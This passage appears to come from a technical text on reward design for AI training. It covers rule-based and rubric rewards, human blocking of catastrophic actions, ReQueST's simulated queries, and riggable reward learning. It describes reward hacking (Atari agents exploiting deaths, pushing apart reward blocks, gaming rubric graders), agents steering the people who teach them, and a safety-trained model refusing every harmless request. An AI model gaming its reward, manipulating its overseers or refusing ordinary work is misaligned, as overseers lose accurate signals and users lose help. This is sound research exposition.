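Two years later, OpenAI gave the job of answering to a language model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote 21 statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user or includes disallowed content. A grader, which is a language model with written instructions and examples, judges whether each statement is true. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ, and the reward is

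total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here R is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and each w is a weight.

The desired answers depend on the request. A refusal is right for someone who wants to build a bomb, and wrong for someone who asks how to steal a base in baseball. The researchers wrote down which answers make a reply ideal, flawed or unacceptable for each type of request. They then had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable, and fitted the weights with this loss for each pair:

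max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

If the better reply leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6. The loss falls to zero once the lead reaches 1. Nobody labelled these replies by hand. The researchers labelled only 518 others, which they used to improve the grader's instructions.

Mu and colleagues compared the resulting model with one that had no safety training and another trained on annotators' safety scores from 1 to 7. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which model had produced them.

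| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Annotators' scores | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is only 1.3 points higher with Rule-Based Rewards than with no safety training, which is within the margin of error. The effect on safety is clearer for unsafe requests from real conversations, where 95.2% of the replies passed a separate safety classifier, compared with 85.7% without safety training.

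The first model trained on the human scores refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the annotated harmless requests included an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had not learned to give needless refusals low scores. Better instructions might have prevented this problem, which the researchers discovered only after training a whole model. They added the missing examples before making the comparison in the table.

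### RLBFF: questions taken from people's comments

OpenAI's statements cover only safety. NVIDIA's method, *reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback*, covers many more subjects by extracting its questions from comments people have already written. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started with comments from over 7,000 annotators on replies to 40,821 prompts. A language model converted each comment into principles with yes-or-no answers. It might turn a complaint about unexplained code into "includes inline comments: no".

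The language model had to quote the part of the comment that supported each answer. Wang and colleagues discarded the 13.8% of principles that the model marked "partially" fulfilled. They also required every annotator of a reply to have raised a similar point, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. This requirement makes the remaining data more reliable but removes valid objections that only one person noticed.

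A reward model then learned to answer "yes" or "no" when given a prompt, a reply and a principle. Its score is the log odds of "yes".

Each example in the chatbot's training comes with one principle, so the program never adds up weighted answers. But a principle's frequency acts as a weight, because principles that appear in more examples have more influence. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common principles.

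Wang and colleagues compared this reward model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and replies. It scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, two tests of picking the better reply, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 78.5% and 68.9%. Part of this lead comes from telling the reward model which principle matters for each category of test. When it had to use "accuracy of information" for every category, its scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%.

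They also trained the language model Qwen3-32B with each method. Its score on Arena Hard v2, an automated test of replies to difficult prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the yes-or-no rewards and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry rewards. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, the yes-or-no reward model in this experiment reasoned in writing before each answer, so the extra computation may explain some of the difference.

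### A new checklist for every prompt

A good answer about a rash has to mention different things from a good answer about a chemical reaction. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid, got 0.9, and "yes" means that the reply avoids the mistake. Another language model grades the reply, and the reward is

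reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They also tested having the grader read the checklist and then give a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle, so a checklist may be most useful as a guide to one overall judgement. Checklists written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of general criteria.

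The table shows results with the single-score version on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors.

| What the grader received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No checklist or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

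A reference answer and a checklist each added about 8 points, and a checklist based on a reference answer added 12. HealthBench may favour models trained on checklists because it uses checklists itself. But on multiple-choice science questions, Gunjal and colleagues also found gains of up to 7% relative to training on plain scores.

A program can answer some of the questions more reliably than a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), code checks items with a definite answer, such as whether the reply gives a particular time, and a language model judges the rest. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) also combines code with a language model, using checklists for 130,000 instructions. Training on these checklists raised a small model's scores on three benchmarks by 5% to 7% of their earlier values.

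### One reply and four questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A risky reply warns her that ibuprofen can make some tablets less effective and says that this depends on which one she takes. It then suggests doubling tonight's dose to compensate. An invented checklist with Gunjal and colleagues' weights gives:

| Question | Weight | Answer |
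|---|---|---|
| Does it warn that ibuprofen can make the tablets less effective? | 1.0 | Yes |
| Does it avoid advising a change of dose? | 0.9 | No |
| Does it say that the answer depends on the tablet? | 0.7 | Yes |
| Is it shorter than 100 words? | 0.3 | Yes |

The reward is 2.0/2.9 = 0.69. A careful reply that meets the first three criteria but runs to 150 words gets 2.6/2.9 = 0.90. One wrong weight or one wrong answer can reverse their order:

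| Case | Risky reply | Careful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and answers as intended | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Designer gives brevity a weight of 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Grader overlooks the dosing advice | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The two replies differ only in length and dosing advice, so their ranking depends only on which of those criteria has more weight. Changing the other weights would change both scores but not the ranking.

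A designer can protect the dosing rule from such mistakes by taking it out of the sum. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else, so the risky reply would get no reward however short it was. Sparrow's formula lacked this hard limit. But a veto also makes a wrong answer from the grader more harmful. If the careful reply tells the user not to double her dose and the grader mistakes this for dosing advice, the reply's reward falls to zero.

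### Choosing the weights

Any set of weights implies a judgement about what matters, even if nobody chose the numbers deliberately. *AutoRule* (2025) gives all its rules equal weight and adds their average to the score of an ordinary reward model. If six of ten rules concerned formatting, formatting would make up 60% of the rule score. Overlapping questions count the same quality twice, so adding a question changes the balance even if the existing weights stay the same.

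Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to ranked example replies, which leaves the decision to whoever ranks them. They also tried setting the weights by hand, which generally led to more needless refusals but sometimes to greater safety. Whether that is better depends on how bad a needless refusal is compared with an unsafe reply, which no fitting procedure can settle.

An overall judgement contains weights too. A person who prefers the careful reply has weighed brevity against danger, but nobody else can inspect the weights she used. Writing a weight down at least lets a doctor object if he thinks 0.9 is too low for dosing advice.

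Designers can also avoid adding the answers together. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities that matter in a robot's behaviour, such as speed or carefulness, and say which of two behaviours is better on each. The robot learns how to act for different target scores on each quality. Someone still has to choose the targets, but a user can change them later without retraining the robot. Across six tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better than methods using success labels or overall comparisons. Some of that gain may come from collecting several answers about each pair, rather than from avoiding fixed weights.

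### Are narrow questions easier to answer?

Sparrow's developers had raters check the same conversations against specific rules and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. Narrower questions improved agreement, though raters still disagreed often.

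The narrow labels also seemed to be better training data. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier to judge each rule separately and another to make a single safe-or-unsafe judgement. When comparing a conversation that broke a rule with one that did not, the rule-by-rule classifier rated the first as riskier 85% of the time, and the general classifier did so 77% of the time. The two classifiers also differed in design, so splitting the question may not explain the whole gap.

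Narrow questions also make mistakes easier to locate. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Researchers can't tell from the preference alone why annotators chose these replies, but they could from a separate question about local resources. When they find a fault in the grader's instructions, they can correct the instructions and regrade everything at once, without asking people to label the data again.

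But some narrow questions are still hard. OpenAI's best grader was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language, but only 82.9% of the time about whether a reply fully answered the request. Judging whether an answer is complete and accurate takes almost as much knowledge as judging whether it is good. Smaller graders did much worse, averaging 75% or less across all the questions.

A question may also not apply to the conversation being graded. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a grader applying a rule about animal protection to a conversation about cybercrime. Neither "yes" nor "no" was a sensible answer, and the grader gave both a low probability. The researchers therefore used the probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the score, which is close to zero in such cases.

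### What a list leaves out

Sparrow's specific rules did not cover every harm. When raters tried to provoke any harmful statement they could think of, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms outside those rules. Glaese and colleagues suggest keeping a general question about harm to find such gaps, even though people agree less about the answer.

Yes-or-no questions about single replies cannot detect faults that appear only across many replies, and neither can comparisons of two replies. For example, Sparrow could follow its rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. In one test of gender stereotypes, its bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 is always stereotyped.

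Omissions from a checklist can also make a model worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on medical and science checklists. Strong AI judges that used the checklists preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the model from before training. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This may be because many criteria require something to be present, and a longer reply with more claims is more likely to include it, but the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

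Keeping an overall judgement alongside the list is a partial remedy. Sparrow, Rule-Based Rewards and *AutoRule* do this by adding a preference score. Mu and colleagues recommend this combination for tasks such as writing an essay, where a rule can forbid slang but comparisons better capture whether the essay is coherent. But the preference score also has errors that training can exploit.

### Satisfying the grader without satisfying the question

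Even with a complete list of criteria, reward hacking is possible if the grader accepts replies that do not meet them. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this with a panel of three stronger AI models that played no part in training. At regular intervals, they looked at criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
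|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39% at first, 65% later | 63% at first, 75% later |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's assessment had levelled off. The model's HealthBench score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score rose until the end of training.

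About 36% of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, only some of which the reply met. In another 35%, the grader credited something the reply did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weaker grader made about seven times as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions. A designer can prevent some errors on multi-part criteria by splitting a requirement such as "name the risk and explain it" into two questions, though this also changes the weights.

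Mu and colleagues' graders looked more reliable when tested on prepared examples. The largest answered individual questions correctly about 94% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all 15 questions about a firm refusal right for only about 37% of replies. But the combined reward ranked a flawed reply above the ideal one in at most 1.5% of comparisons, because small errors rarely outweighed large differences in quality.

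### Where people still check

For Sparrow, people supplied the labels, and a trained model predicted their answers during reinforcement learning. In most later designs, a language model answers the questions from the start, and people check only a sample.

| Work | Who answers during training | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Glaese and colleagues | A model trained on people's rule labels | People try to make the chatbot break its rules |
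| Mu and colleagues | A language model | 518 labelled replies, then a blind evaluation on 353 prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | A model trained on people's converted comments | Three volunteers check 126 conversions |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model | Tests of graders on answers that practitioners had approved |
| Torne and colleagues | A model trained on people's comparisons | People compare new behaviour after each round |

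In Wang and colleagues' check, the majority of the volunteers agreed with 88.9% of the conversions, but the volunteers agreed with one another only moderately. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used also consists of language models. It agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with each other, so it is a useful reference, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the grader it is meant to check.

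OpenAI's 518 labelled replies were synthetic examples from before reinforcement learning, so the grader's accuracy on them may not hold for the replies that the policy later learns to write. To measure its accuracy on those replies, people would have to label new ones as training goes on.

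## Asking about dangerous behaviour without letting it happen

A delivery robot that learns by trial and error has to cross a busy road to learn that doing so is dangerous. Human feedback doesn't prevent this if the owner labels only what the robot has already done, because she can label the crossing "unsafe" only after a driver has had to brake. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives two more examples: a robot that drives into a ditch and a program that emails something embarrassing to its user's boss. Researchers call the problem of avoiding such harm during learning *safe exploration*.

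Chatbot replies are easier to judge safely than physical actions, because an annotator can read a dangerous reply without it being sent to a user. Physical actions need a separate arrangement for this. A person can review the system's actions before they happen and block dangerous ones, or the system can act in a simulator and ask a person about the result.

Punishing each mistake afterwards may not be enough, even when the mistakes are tolerable. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a program to play the video game Pong and counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle came near the bottom of the screen. The program received a penalty larger than any reward it could get in a game, yet it never entirely stopped going there. The researchers attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier as they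 learn new things. In one program that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. Attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the program always take its most probable action.

### A person who blocks actions

To address this, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame of a slowed-down game. When the program was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action and a safe one replaced it. The program still received a penalty for trying. Each block is an "unacceptable" label on an action that never happened, and each action the person lets through counts as acceptable. Unlike in the Tetris experiment, a lack of response is informative here, because the person has to check every frame.

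After about four and a half hours, the person stopped and a classifier trained on these labels took over. It stayed in place for as long as the program ran, so it no longer mattered if the program forgot what it had learned. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to avoid missing catastrophes, even if that meant blocking some harmless actions. They tested the method on three Atari games. In each game, a program without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes.

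| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

In Pong, the same classifier also stopped every catastrophe by programs it had not been trained on, including a program that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

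Road Runner was harder because the program could score more by dying. A coyote chases the player, and a death at the right moment sends the player back through the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the program had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier missed this, presumably because the position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight.

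The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames. Retraining the classifier on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The rate did not reach zero, and a program that keeps exploring will keep exposing the classifier to behaviour that nobody labelled.

All three catastrophes were also easy to judge, because changing the action at the last moment could avert them. A person can block a robot from stepping into the road without knowing much about deliveries. Blocking is much harder when the mistake that causes the harm comes long before it, as when a Pong player loses a point because of a move made hundreds of frames earlier.

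### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. Examples came this quickly only because an untrained program often tries to enter the forbidden zone. The better a system already behaves, the longer it takes to collect each example of danger. Once the program had learned to avoid the zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

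Human oversight also takes longer when dangerous places are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, a program might need 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee this.

To save time, a program can involve the person only in unfamiliar surroundings. In *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019), the program counts how many questions it has already asked in similar surroundings, f, and pauses for advice with probability p^f. It therefore always asks the first time. With p = 0.5, it asks only a quarter of the time after two questions, while with p = 0.99 it still asks 37% of the time after 100.

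When the program pauses, it proposes two actions and the person says which is better. She can also answer "neither", which labels both actions unacceptable and requires the program to propose again. This option adds a threshold for acceptability, which comparisons normally lack.

Frye and Feige tested the method on small grid worlds with a programmed supervisor that never made a mistake. A real supervisor could approve a dangerous action by accident, and the program would then carry it out. The program would also stop asking about places that look familiar, whether or not they are safe.

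### ReQueST: judging behaviour that never happened

Blocking takes a lot of human time mainly because the person has to wait for danger to come up. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead generates hypothetical dangerous behaviour so that the person can give feedback on it immediately.

The program first learns a simulator from recordings of earlier behaviour. Given a situation and an action, the simulator predicts the next situation. The recordings need no labels or rewards and can come from random actions, experts or past accidents.

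Next, the program uses the simulator to invent behaviours for a person to judge. Ideally it would choose those whose labels would most improve the final policy, but that is too hard to calculate, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler objectives. The program invents one behaviour for each. The examples in the table come from a racing game in which the car should cover as much new road as possible and stay off the grass.

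| What the program looks for | Why a label would help | Example in the racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain: four copies of the reward model disagree | It settles what the model does not know | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted good | It exposes reward hacking | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Predicted bad | It adds examples of danger | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
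| Novel: unlike anything labelled so far | It covers neglected situations | The car stands still |

The person labels each step of each behaviour good, neutral or unsafe. The program retrains the reward model on all the labels, converts the classes into a reward as described earlier, and invents new behaviours. These show what the model currently rates as good and bad, so the person can check what it has learned before any robot moves. She stops when she agrees with its ratings and the behaviours it is uncertain about seem ambiguous to her too.

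The system acts in the real world only after this. It uses the simulator to search for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first part of that sequence, and then plans again.

### Informative or realistic

A program that only looks for the most informative behaviour may invent something impossible. ReQueST therefore chooses the behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

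J(τ) is the score on one of the four objectives, and p(τ) is the behaviour's probability according to the simulator. The number λ sets how much weight realism gets.

Suppose the delivery robot's program searches for uncertain behaviour and compares three candidates. The numbers are invented, and the last three columns give the total for different values of λ.

| Behaviour | J | log p | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
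|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives along the pavement | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Crosses the busy road | 3 | −5 | 3 | 2.5 | −2 |
| Floats above the traffic | 5 | −50 | 5 | 0 | −45 |

With λ = 0, the program generates a question about floating, which the owner cannot sensibly judge and the robot will never do. With λ = 1, it generates a question about an ordinary trip, from which it learns little. The middle value produces the useful question about the road.

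The best λ varied between Reddy and colleagues' experiments. In the racing game, the program did best when every invented step had to follow the simulator's predictions exactly. Without that limit, the images were hard to interpret. In a navigation task, the program did best with λ = 0, because it had to ask about places it could not reach from its starting point in one step. For recognising handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best.

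### How well invented behaviour worked

In the navigation task, the program started near its goal during training but near a trap in the final test. The classifiers described earlier had learned only from places the program visited, so they led to failure 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe position as unsafe, and its policy never entered the trap.

Those classifiers also scored places beyond the goal as good, and ReQueST's reward model at first made the same mistake. But when the program searched for behaviour with a high predicted reward, it found positions in the far corner. These were labelled "neutral", and the mistake disappeared before the policy could exploit it.

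But this test provides little evidence about learned simulators. The researchers wrote the navigation simulator by hand, and each question concerned a single jump from the start to any point on the map. They also designed the task so that a method restricted to reachable places would fail. When the final test began from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes worse.

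The racing game is a better test, because the program learned its simulator from images and the final test resembled training. ReQueST still outperformed methods that asked about real driving, which rarely included unsafe situations. It also outperformed a program that asked about random behaviours from the same simulator, so its advantage came partly from how it chose its questions. Performance fell most when the questions left out behaviours predicted to be bad.

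In every experiment a formula gave the labels. These simulated users never got tired, misread a blurred image or disagreed about what was unsafe.

### Real people in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with people. Their program saw a simulated arena from a first-person view and had to "eat" three apples by moving close to them. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the program stepped on a button. One version of the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as unsafe.

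Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and do everything except fall. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 recordings, from which the program learned its simulator. Feedback took only 10 hours, in which one contractor judged 500 clips of random simulated behaviour and then 200 clips that the program had optimised for a very high or very low predicted reward.

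The resulting policy ate two of the three apples on average, while a policy that moved at random ate one and fell in about half its attempts. A standard reinforcement learning program with access to the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of its unsafe events were contractors' own falls while recording.

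The researchers also removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including the feedback. The policy was about as safe as before. For this task, the simulator did not need to be trained on falls, as long as people could judge behaviour close to the edge.

In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the program's reward, so the blocks represented its reward mechanism. The standard program pushed them apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the attempt, and it barely learned to collect apples. ReQueST's policy touched the blocks far less and was the only one that could do the task. Its reward came from people's judgements of simulated clips, so moving the blocks did not increase it.

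There are two reasons to be careful about the safety claim. The researchers chose some of the reward model's settings by checking how the policy performed in the "real" arena, and they acknowledge that nobody could do this where mistakes matter. Planning was also slow, taking 15 minutes on 50 machines to compute an attempt of about 15 seconds.

### Labels against drawn curves

Most of the feedback in this experiment came as curves rather than labels. The contractor watched each clip and drew a curve with the mouse, in effect rating every moment. The curve was higher when the program was closer to an apple and at the very bottom when it was near the edge.

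Rahtz and colleagues repeated the training with the three labels from the original ReQueST: "good" for eating an apple, "unsafe" for being near the edge, and "neutral" for everything else. The resulting policy barely managed to eat one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success, whereas a curve provided information whenever an apple was in view.

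This is strong evidence against labelling only rare successes, but weaker evidence against labels in general, because the curves tracked distance while the labels tracked eating. Labelling every step towards an apple "good" would have produced far more positive examples, but the researchers did not test this.

The curves also caused a problem that the labels did not. A policy that maximises closeness will walk up to an apple and stay there. To make it eat, the researchers added a programmed bonus whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The policy sometimes collected this bonus by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and looking back.

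For danger, the curves worked like labels anyway, because the instructions told contractors to treat the edge as all or nothing. If the program wasn't far enough away, the curve had to go straight to the bottom. A fine scale helps when judging distance to an apple, but the contractors needed only two classes for the edge.

### Driving inside the simulator

Generating behaviour by optimisation takes a lot of computation, and the person has to wait while the program retrains and prepares the next questions. In *DROPJ*, the method Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, the user produces the behaviour instead. She drives a car inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, occasionally crashing on purpose. The program then cuts her drives into clips and shows them to her in pairs.

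For each pair, she first says whether each clip is safe. Only if both are safe does she say which she prefers. The program turns her answers into a target for the Bradley–Terry probability, and the designer chooses how strong each target is. With one suggested setting, the targets are:

| Her answers | Target probability for the winner |
|---|---|
| One clip is safe and the other is not | 100% |
| Both are safe and she prefers one | 75% |
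| Both are safe and equally good | 50% |
| Both are unsafe | 50% |

Training towards 75% stops widening the winner's lead once its score is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 higher, while training towards 100% keeps widening a safe clip's lead over an unsafe one. Using both targets combines labels and comparisons in one loss without choosing a fixed reward for each class.

Under the rule in the last row, the program treats two unacceptable options as equal. The delivery robot's owner finds both the flowerbed and the busy road unacceptable, so the program might choose the road when the pavement is closed. Kazantzidis and colleagues avoid this in a second version, where the person states a preference for every pair and names the most serious danger in either clip, such as hitting another car. More serious dangers get stronger targets.

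They also claim to prove that such targets make the reward model put safety first. The proof shows only that an answer about safety changes an undecided model more than an ordinary preference does, twice as much with the settings above. Many ordinary preferences could still outweigh a few answers about danger.

The tests used real drivers on the racing game and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that clips from the user's own driving needed much less computing than other ways of generating clips. Comparisons led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback. Adding the safety questions could make the driving significantly safer, though performance or another aspect of safety sometimes got worse. An earlier method, described in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), combined comparisons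 with a learned simulator but had been tested only on error-free programmed answers.

When the user drives, she will visit the dangers she thinks of, but she may miss mistakes she would never have imagined, which ReQueST's search for behaviour with a high predicted reward can find. The two sources of clips could be combined, but this would bring back some of the computing.

### When the simulator is wrong

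People who judge simulated behaviour can judge only what the simulator shows. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The contractors had instructions to draw zero when they could not tell what was happening. The reward model therefore learned to treat such moments as neutral, whatever would really have happened.

A simulator's errors are worse when they are convincing than when they are blurred. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which a faulty simulator lets a robot pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A person comparing the two routes may well prefer the shorter one. That preference then rewards the policy for exploiting the simulator's mistake, even though the robot would drive into the wall in the real maze.

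They propose asking which of two simulated clips is more physically realistic. Anyone can see that a robot should not pass through a wall, even someone who could not steer it through the maze. The answers train the simulator instead of the reward model:

P(clip 1 is more realistic) = σ(log p(clip 1) − log p(clip 2))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the simulator's log probability in place of the reward. But a comparison gives at most one bit of information, and a simulator has far more to learn than a reward model. A simulator trained from scratch on comparisons needed about a million of them to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded steps.

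Repairing an existing simulator took much less feedback. RENEW starts its clips in places where several copies of the simulator disagree. On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of comparisons from random starting points raised it to 93.2%. But a program supplied these answers by checking the true maze, so the experiments do not show how well people would do.

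At 97.2% accuracy, a route of 50 steps would be free of errors only 24% of the time if errors were equally likely at every step and independent. A policy that searches for high predicted reward will also tend to find the errors that make the prediction too high.

### What the recordings and the person have to supply

Asking about simulated behaviour moves the danger to an earlier stage, because somebody has to record the behaviour the simulator learns from. Reddy and colleagues recorded random actions, which would be unacceptable in a real car. They point out that one simulator can serve many tasks, so people need not repeat the risky recording for each one. The contractors who made recordings for Rahtz and colleagues were careful but still sometimes fell. Recording work that people are doing anyway, such as ordinary deliveries, adds no new accidents.

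However, ordinary recordings may leave out the situations that matter. In the arena, people could get near the edge without falling. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor can't come close to breaking it in the same way, because the cup is safe until the robot lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording cheap substitutes, such as dropped plastic cups, and hoping that the simulator generalises. For a task like helicopter aerobatics, only a few experts could make the recordings.

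People are particularly hard to simulate. Whether the delivery robot can safely edge into the road depends on how drivers react, and they may react differently once they are used to the robot. Saunders and colleagues argued in 2017 that simulating people accurately was infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

Finally, the person has to recognise danger when she sees it. Reddy and colleagues doubt that a user could meaningfully judge from simulated steps how a public transport system or a long course of drug treatment is being managed. A dangerous step can look harmless in a clip that ends before the consequences appear, and the person will then label it "good" or "neutral". Rahtz and colleagues expect people to be able to recognise danger in tasks of current practical interest, but not necessarily in future systems, which might interfere with their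 own reward in ways that people cannot detect.

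## When the learner can influence the answers: the theory

In ReQueST, people finish giving feedback before the policy starts to act, so nothing the policy does can change their answers. Most systems do not separate these two stages. In Christiano and colleagues' training loop, a person keeps answering questions while the policy learns. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton that goes further. In their proposal, a neural network would keep turning a system's interactions with its user and surroundings into a reward, for example by combining heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter.

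When learning and acting overlap, the policy's behaviour affects both how much reward it earns and what counts as reward. The policy can score highly by doing what a person wants, or by steering the person's answers towards something easier to achieve. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) traces the problem to a conflict between following current values and learning future ones, which gives a system an incentive to manipulate what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out which learning processes allow such manipulation.

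### A child asks a parent

Their main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. A child who adopts the banker's reward function will earn a reward of 10, and one who adopts the doctor's will earn 1. The difference shows only that the banker's reward is easier to get, not that banking is the better career.

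Whether asking a parent counts as learning depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
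| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A process is *riggable* if the learner's actions can change its expected outcome, and *unriggable* otherwise. In the last row, the child determines its career by choosing which parent to ask, and a child who maximises reward asks the mother.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if its outcome depends only on facts that the learner cannot change. When the parents agree, their shared opinion is such a fact, and either parent can reveal it. When their opinions are independent, they disagree half the time, and then the child's choice of parent decides the career. The process is then influenceable, even though the child can't use it to get the career it prefers, because it can't tell in advance which parent will say "banker".

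### The definitions in symbols

Armstrong and colleagues describe everything a system does and observes as a history, h. A learning process, ρ, is a rule that gives each possible reward function R a probability once the history is complete, written P(R | h, ρ). The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over reward functions. The *prior*, ξ, contains the system's initial beliefs about its environment, such as what each parent will say. The history appears twice in the inner sum. R(h) is how well the system did according to R, and P(R | h, ρ) is how far its own history made R the standard.

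To define riggability, they average the reward functions that a history leads to:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

The process is unriggable if, from every point the system can reach, the expected value of e(h) is the same for all policies. With independent parents, asking either one gives an expected value of (R_banker + R_doctor)/2. When the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her gives R_banker and asking him gives R_doctor, so the process is riggable.

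Any proper Bayesian learner meets a similar condition, called *conservation of expected evidence*, which requires its current belief to equal the belief it expects, on average, to have later. For example, someone who is certain that tomorrow's test will convince her of a claim should already believe it.

A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule, η, that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

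P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ. The history can change the system's belief about which environment it is in, but the environment alone determines the reward.

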